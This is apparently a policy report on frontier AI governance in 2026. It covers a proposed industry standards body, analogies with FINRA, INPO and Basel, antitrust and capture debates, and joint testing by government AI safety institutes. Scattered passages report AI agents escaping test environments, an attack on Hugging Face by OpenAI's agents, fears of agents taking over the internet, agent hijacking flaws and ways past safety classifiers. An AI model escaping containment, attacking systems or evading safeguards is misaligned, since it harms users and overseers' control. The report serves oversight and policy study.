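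In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American organisation to test the most capable models before their public release. He wrote that industry should provide most of the money so that the organisation could attract first-rate technical staff and afford the computing power for large-scale tests. Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary.

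On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies first wanted the federal government to oversee it. That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). By late September the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

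The Authority would reportedly write standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and set the requirements for certifying outside auditors. This is a smaller role than Hassabis proposed, because writing a standard for a test is much cheaper than running the test and leaves the result with the developer. The developer of a model with strong hacking skills might run an agreed set of intrusion tests and hire an auditor from the Authority's list. If the model escaped its test environment, the developer would report this in an agreed format. Reports about the plan do not explain what would happen if the model did badly in the tests.

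Other institutions probably need the Authority's certification of auditors more than its other functions, since the accord and the Illinois law both rely on auditors who have few standards to work from. A state could save a lot of work by accepting the Authority's list of certified auditors, but the companies under audit would then help decide who is fit to audit them. That could be worse than the arrangement in Gujarat, where plants chose their auditors but did not license them.

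The reports name only the three founders, so it is also unclear whether Meta or xAI would join, or whether a small company could join on equal terms. The six signatories of the accord have separately agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but nobody has explained how those meetings would relate to the Authority. The Authority's scope is unclear too, since "frontier AI" could mean the few most capable models or everything above a fixed amount of computing power.

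An aggregator's report that the Authority launched in October is probably mistaken. On 30 November OpenAI, one of its founders, was still proposing a starting point for shared standards and complaining that it didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable ones, which would be odd if the Authority were already running.

### The comparison with FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) took its present form in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individual brokers. The industry pays for it, but its power comes from federal law, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The table compares FINRA with the founders' reported plans for the AI body.

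| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public, by law | Nobody |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, usually after public comment | Nobody outside the body |
| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | Outside auditors, with no reported inspectors of its own |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, and expulsion, which ends a firm's business with the public | None announced |
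| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |

A broker that FINRA expels can no longer serve the public, while a developer that the Authority expelled could keep selling its model. Its customers might leave, but only if they knew about the expulsion and cared. The Authority could have more power over developers if insurers or government buyers required membership, although nothing suggests that any of them plan to.

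Congress could not simply give the Authority FINRA's powers either. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably forbids a private body to put a company out of business on its own authority. An AI regulator on this model would therefore need a competent agency to oversee it. The federal centre that tests AI models would be an obvious candidate, but it has only $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

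FINRA's record is mixed even with legal backing. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotations, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to police those dealers. The SEC concluded in 1996 that it had failed, and the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The association had protected its members at the expense of their customers, and it changed because the SEC could force it to.

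Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that those who did were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many soon found work at another firm. FINRA evidently tolerates a good deal of repeat misconduct. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. If the AI body kept its incident reports confidential, researchers could not study model developers in the same way.

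### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Public trust in chemical companies collapsed, and the industry feared much stricter regulation. Canadian producers started a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year. In 1988 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership.

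Member companies promised to follow six codes containing 106 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. For the first decade or so, the association required no outside inspection and did not expel anyone for falling short. The Frontier Model Forum now works in a similar way, except that it doesn't make following its advice a condition of membership.

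Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using official data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies, allowing for plant size and the kind of chemicals made. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse pollution were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the reputation than to reduce their pollution. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because careless companies can go unnoticed among careful ones.

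A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the characteristics of the companies that joined it. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part increased their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants whose owners did not.

In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an industrial accident by about 69 per cent. Like the pollution result, this estimate depends on statistical corrections for which companies chose to join, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The difference between the two results makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and can kill its workers, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Companies therefore already want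 to prevent accidents, and a voluntary code may help them do it better.

An AI agent that breaks out during testing is a little like an explosion, because it embarrasses the developer and interrupts its work. A released model that helps criminals attack hospitals is more like pollution. If the comparison holds, the Authority could do a fair amount to prevent breakouts but much less to make a company withhold a profitable model.

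The chemical association eventually made independent certification a condition of membership.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

American nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own safety standards. That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

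About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team spends around two weeks watching people work and reviewing how the plant handles faults, then rates the plant. INPO does not publish the ratings, but the chief executives learn one another's results at an annual meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought embarrassment in front of peers was one of its strongest tools.

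A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Reactors produced 56 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and 90 per cent in 2002, a measure that partly reflects reliability. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for these improvements, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after 1979.

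Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and senior executives left. Peer pressure worked on most companies, but when one ignored it, INPO needed an agency that could close the plant.

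The operators also have financial ties. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they own collectively, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Under the Price–Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the owner's liability insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. One operator's carelessness can therefore cost all the others money, as well as turn the public against nuclear power.

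Some of this already applies to AI companies. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's agents, but the investigations and bills that followed also affected Anthropic and Google. However, the companies do not share liability, and no American official has a general power to stop a training run. Congress could create a shared liability pool modelled on the Price–Anderson Act. Cristian Trout (2024), who studied the nuclear precedent for AI, recommended strict liability for catastrophic accidents, with compulsory insurance. It would be hard to decide who should pay into a pool, because a company that trains a dangerous model may be small or foreign.

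Competition is the other obstacle. For most of INPO's early history, American power companies sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another how to maintain a valve. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see valuable secrets. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, but mostly with models that were already public. Testing a finished model from outside reveals much less than INPO's inspectors learn from two weeks in a plant's control room.

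Embedded evaluators may be a better substitute for INPO's teams. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each frontier company give outsiders such as METR permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices, including during training. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR is a non-profit and not a competitor, so sharing secrets with it is less of a problem. But a bank supervisor reports to an agency that can punish the bank, and METR has no such agency to report to.

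### Antitrust limits on cooperation

American antitrust law is a problem for a body run by three leading competitors, because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (2025) identifies three concerns about cooperation between AI developers: they might restrict output, divide up the market, or share commercially sensitive information.

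The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared method for measuring cyber skills leaves each company free to release whatever it likes, and courts would probably accept it if it had clear benefits. An agreement to delay such a model's release by three months restricts output directly. Judges normally condemn that kind of agreement without weighing the reasons for it, and they have not accepted safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right. It held that antitrust law assumes competition is good for the public and that only Congress can decide otherwise.

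In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent one. The companies also face private lawsuits, including some over pacing.

Writing standards can also violate antitrust law. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wiring, packed a meeting with new voters to keep plastic pipe out of the National Electrical Code. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the private association that writes the code had an economic interest in it. A 2004 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a standards body's work and can limit damages against it. But the law covers only bodies with an open process, balanced interests and a right of appeal, and it does not protect the companies that take part. These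 conditions would give the Authority good reason to admit smaller developers and outsiders, even if it didn't otherwise want to.

FINRA faces less antitrust risk because the SEC oversees it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates fixed by the stock exchange, because the SEC had the power to review them. By giving up on federal oversight, the founders of the AI body also lost their best chance of similar protection.

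Several groups want the government to clarify the antitrust rules. An article in Lawfare argues that fear of investigation discourages useful safety work, and it quotes Anthropic's own request for clarity. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has asked the antitrust agencies for guidance that covers safety testing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, asks in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) for clear protection for exchanges of aggregated, anonymous or delayed data. Such protection might not help much with AI incidents, because the most useful report is prompt and specific about which model escaped and how.

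Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. This would work well for testing standards but less well for a joint delay.

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. According to Fladgate, he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought an exemption while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

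Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, given what the securities dealers did. A waiver could limit the danger by covering only named safety measures and requiring a government official to attend the meetings. Congress could avoid the problem more simply by imposing the delay itself, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another.

### The charge of regulatory capture

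Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation. Existing companies often want rules that are cheap for them to follow but expensive for newcomers.

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has been the most prominent person to accuse Anthropic of this. In October 2025 he claimed that the company was spreading fear as part of a capture strategy and damaging start-ups. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for long queues. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argued that if Anthropic managed to "write the rules of the road", it could force its own constrained vision of AI on other companies.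 The article warned that this would help Chinese competitors, which don't have to follow American rules.

Rivals have made the complaint too. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them, who can take part, and whose interests they protect. This criticism applies more strongly to the planned Authority than to a statute, since a legislature has to hear from Cohere's side before it votes.

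Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar worry from the opposite direction. He thinks regulation is necessary and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning that race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf therefore doesn't want Amodei to decide how fast everyone may go.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation and medicines do, for example, though both have a few very large companies and high costs of entry. Kahn's reply therefore counters the claim that regulation would ruin AI, but not the claim that it would favour the leading companies.

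Each rule is better judged by its content than by the motives of the people proposing it. Amodei has asked for both compulsory audits and a compulsory wait after training a model that advances the frontier. Audits favour the leaders unless the law exempts small companies. The wait would first delay whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up, so a company that wanted to entrench its lead would be unlikely to choose it.

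Capture is harder to prevent in a voluntary body. FINRA's public governors outnumber those from the industry, and members can't withhold fees over a decision they dislike. The Authority's founders would presumably provide most of its money and could leave. Hassabis is right that testing on this scale needs industry funding, but Congress could make the contributions compulsory and let someone else set the budget, much as the researchers in Gujarat paid auditors from a central fund.

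### The founders' own calls for law

The companies behind the Authority have not presented it as a replacement for legislation. The day after a White House executive order on AI in June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. It proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. That month Amodei argued that the order should go further and require testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Critics accused him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted.

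In September Amodei said he also wanted voluntary standards, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", he said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He had become convinced that companies must slow down, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, which in its full form could let a model build a better version of itself without human guidance, perhaps faster than people could check the result. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

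His 30 November essay was more specific about the law he wanted. The table lists the essay's five principles, as summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), alongside what a voluntary body could achieve.

| Principle | What the law would require | What the Authority could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks before training, internal use and release, and disclose serious incidents | Agree a common format for members |
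| Testing and audits | Government or licensed outsiders test models, and officials can block release, training or internal use | Certify auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's | Recommend it |
| Waiting period | Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials can extend the wait | Very little, because a joint delay might violate antitrust law |
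| Safety standards that rise with capability | Officials can stop training or deployment if the safeguards are too weak | Write the standards |

A voluntary body could do useful preparation for most of these principles, but three depend on an official who can stop a company or prolong a delay. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused by carelessness. Industries that set out to capture regulation usually ask for federal law that overrides stricter state rules and shields compliant companies from liability.

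Anthropic has started its own trial of the waiting period, at 14 days instead of 60 to 90. The trial shows why Amodei wants somebody else to enforce the rule. Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security research during the wait, and the company itself decides which research counts, as the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Much work on making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, so safety research can be hard to distinguish from other development.

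On the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman. It proposes shared industry standards that would limit how far AI systems can exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety measures improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which has become harder as models improve.

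To decide where the thresholds lie, OpenAI suggests using a measure called perplexity alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. More generally, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

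where N is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one. A lower score means better prediction.

One number is easier to compare than a long safety report, and OpenAI says it will publish its own progress even though this is commercially sensitive. But the score depends on the text used, and a model does better on text it saw in training. Companies also divide text into pieces differently, which changes N. A fair comparison would need a secret text, a common way of counting and a neutral tester, all of which a standards body could supply. Perplexity would still be a poor measure of skills a model gains from later training, such as breaking into computer systems, so the other tests would matter at least as much.

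Unlike OpenAI's June blueprint, its statement is a proposal for the industry that does not depend on a new law. It calls on every frontier developer to be willing to give up building superintelligence rather than surrender human control. A developer that disagreed would face no penalty. Amodei argues that only a law can secure general compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

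Legislators had begun to move in his direction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California lawmakers unveiled proposals in November, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

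## Joint testing by government AI safety institutes

Governments already test some frontier models before release, mostly because developers let them. This work falls to AI safety institutes, government bodies that examine advanced models and develop ways to measure them. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. An international network now has ten members and has run three joint exercises to find out why the same test can give different results when different testers run it. The network has begun to write guidance based on what it learned, but it cannot require anyone to follow that guidance.

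### Access by agreement

In June 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The promise had no legal force and few details. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), anything close to access before a release. The institute is not a regulator and cannot demand a model or block a launch.

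The American institute, which is part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article concluded that every major American frontier developer now takes part, a count that leaves out Meta and Amazon. Microsoft also made a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

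The agreements let the American institute, by then called CAISI, evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified facilities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unavailable to the public. Developers benefit because government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that companies cannot legally learn.

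CAISI's announcement does not mention any right to publish results. The two institutes published joint reports on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but most results have stayed private. UK AISI has also published results without naming the models. In May 2024, for example, it identified five models only by colours. Some secrecy is sensible, and even Canada's institute, which argues for as much openness as possible, would withhold test questions about weapons and methods for defeating safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

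A developer that declines a test breaks no law in Britain or the United States. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. The EU is the exception because its AI Office, a member of the network, has been able to evaluate models under the AI Act without the developer's consent since August 2026.

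### CAISI's new mission and small budget

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He directed it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", meaning cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also told it to help companies write voluntary standards and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

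Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society objected to the change in the institute's mission in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025). The old institute's mission had included working with academics and civil society, while the new centre is "industry's primary point of contact" and aims for American dominance of international AI standards. She added that bias and discrimination had often received too little attention even before the change. The testing changed less than the mission, and Tom's Hardware judged that the centre's main job had stayed much the same.

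The centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that NIST's director would run the centre in the meantime. Congress has never established the centre by statute, so a future commerce secretary could reshape it as easily as Lutnick did.

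Security agencies have since taken over part of this work. The June 2026 order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of cyber capability. These agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to selected partners.

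The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework but did not disclose the text, the measurements or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later found that the framework was still secret. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, but it also prevents anyone outside the process from using the threshold as a standard.

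CAISI also stopped publishing its reviews. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about the pause. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

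By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, and the halt to public reports makes that fear more credible.

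### The international network

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At that meeting, the members agreed in a statement that assessments of the risks of advanced AI should be transparent and reproducible, but they did not set a level of acceptable risk.

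Members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed to change the network's mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that Britain had taken over as coordinator. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes did. The new name is fairly accurate, because members compare ways of measuring models and have never jointly decided whether a model is safe to release.

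### Three exercises and what they standardised

Each joint exercise gave several institutes the same models and tasks, so that any disagreement would reveal a problem with the method.

| Results announced | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | General knowledge, answering accurately from a given text, and multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Two models with downloadable weights | Ten | Resisting requests for help with crime, privacy violations and copyright infringement, and attempts to bypass safeguards |
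| July 2025 | Six, without names: two agents and two judges for leaks and fraud, and two agents for cyber skills | Nine for leaks and fraud | About 1,500 tasks on leaks and fraud, plus two public sets of hacking challenges |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, which was a pilot. Testers can get different scores from identical model weights if they word the instructions differently, run the model on different software or mark answers by different rules. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* quotes the main lesson of the early exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

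Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second joint test, which aimed to develop a shared way to check whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). Models sometimes had weaker safeguards outside English. Literal translations of prompts could miss how people in a country would really ask for something harmful, and automated judges did not always agree with human reviewers.

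The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. Singapore's institute led the part on leaks and fraud, in which an agent might be asked to misuse personal data and have the tools to do it. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and members translated the material and marked results in their own languages. In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of tasks. The best rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, compared with up to about 99 per cent in the earlier exercise with chatbots. The two exercises used different models and topics, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much harder it is to make agents safe.

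Marking the results was itself a problem. The institutes used two language models as judges and had people check their verdicts. One judge disagreed with the people on about 23 per cent of cases and the other on about 28 per cent, usually by being too lenient. If people would pass 350 of 1,000 tasks, and a judge disagreed on 280 and was too lenient every time, it would pass 630, raising the score from 35 to 63 per cent. Real errors go both ways, so the distortion would be smaller, but an institute that relied only on the judge could still report a badly wrong result.

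UK AISI led the cyber part and ran it with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They began with identical settings: ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7, which controls how random the model's choices are. Each then varied some of these. One model did worse as the temperature rose, while the other barely changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although a more capable model might make better use of the tokens.

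The two models also ran into software faults on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. For example, a model might solve 40 tasks out of 100 and meet faults on 24 of the other 60. Its score is 40 per cent if the testers count those 24 as failures, and about 53 per cent (40 out of 76) if they leave them out. A developer with a 50 per cent threshold could therefore release the model or withhold it depending on how testers count faults, which few company frameworks mention.

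Based on the cyber tests, the participants recommended that testers try out settings on a few tasks before the full test, set the token limit above the point where more tokens stop helping, and check that every task is solvable. Trying out settings to find the best ones for each model reveals what it can do, but it means that two models are no longer tested under identical conditions.

In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, which members discussed at a meeting in Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators and builds on NIST's guidance for benchmark tests. It explains how to choose a test that fits its purpose, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability, keep logs and fix faults. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. The network went from pilot to written text in less than two years, less than half the time ISO/IEC 42001 took,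 though only ten members had to agree. No certifier checks whether evaluators follow the guidance.

### Do the findings change releases?

The clearest documented fixes date from 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a known way of hijacking agents could control the computer during a session and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also changed some safeguards after UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports of ways to get help with biological misuse.

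Anthropic reported the same month that the two institutes had found ways past its classifiers, including one that worked on many kinds of harmful request. It redesigned part of the system in response. Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose, but they are specific enough to suggest that the testing was useful. However, the repairs took little effort, and fixing a flaw in a day is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than missing a launch.

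A longer interruption in June 2026 came from a government order, not a voluntary agreement. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and stop foreign nationals from using them, and the company disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns (NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). CAISI could not have issued that order. OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its own internal tests. There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer delaying a launch mainly because of an institute's findings.

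Most tests have had no visible effect, partly because the results are secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI's 40 evaluations found nothing serious, led to quiet repairs, or produced warnings that developers ignored. Its public tests of Chinese models could not have delayed a release or led to a recall, because anyone could already download the weights. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That finding may have influenced some customers.

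France's institute recommends that evaluators establish at the start which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. An access agreement could apply this by requiring the developer to delay a release for an agreed period if testers found a certain kind of flaw.

### The Basel Committee's voluntary rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the best-known example of officials turning informal agreements into national law. Central bankers from ten major economies created it in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force.

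In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed that international banks should hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the money that shareholders lose before depositors lose any. A bank needed $8 million in capital for $100 million in ordinary business loans, but only $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, which counted half as much. More than 100 countries eventually wrote a version of the rule into their laws or regulations.

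This worked largely because committee members could enforce at home what they had agreed in Basel. A bank supervisor can order a bank to raise capital and ultimately take away its licence. In the network, only the EU's AI Office has comparable powers over general-purpose models. Britain's institute would have to persuade ministers to propose a law.

Market pressure brought reluctant countries into international rules on bank capital. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on joint capital rules and raised the prospect of applying them to foreign banks. Japanese banks needed to operate in New York and London, so Japan had good reason to join a wider agreement. Investors later added to the pressure by comparing banks' capital ratios. AI developers face little such pressure from the institutes, although the EU market could create some. If the AI Office adopted the network's methods for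 its own evaluations, American companies that sell in Europe would have a commercial reason to use them.

Since 2012 the committee has also reviewed whether members' rules match what they agreed to, and it publishes the grades. In 2014 it rated the EU "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, but the EU kept some of its exceptions for years. Peer review can evidently embarrass a government without making it change its rules. The institutes have checked one another's work, as when Australia, Japan and South Korea verified Singapore's marking in the third exercise, but nobody grades whether the member governments use the guidance.

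The Basel accords also offer warnings. A 2004 revision let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, which helped some of them hold too little capital before the 2008 financial crisis. Company safety frameworks give AI developers similar discretion. Banks have lobbied hard against later rules, and American regulators retreated from a strict proposal in 2024. But the 1988 accord set a minimum capital level that outsiders could check against a bank's accounts. The network has agreed on ways to measure models but has set no score at which a developer should hold one back.

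### Proposals for a formal role in standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three groups in which the institutes could help write standards. It rates each on responsiveness (how fast the group could write and revise standards), legitimacy and technical expertise.

| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
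|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee, SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model |

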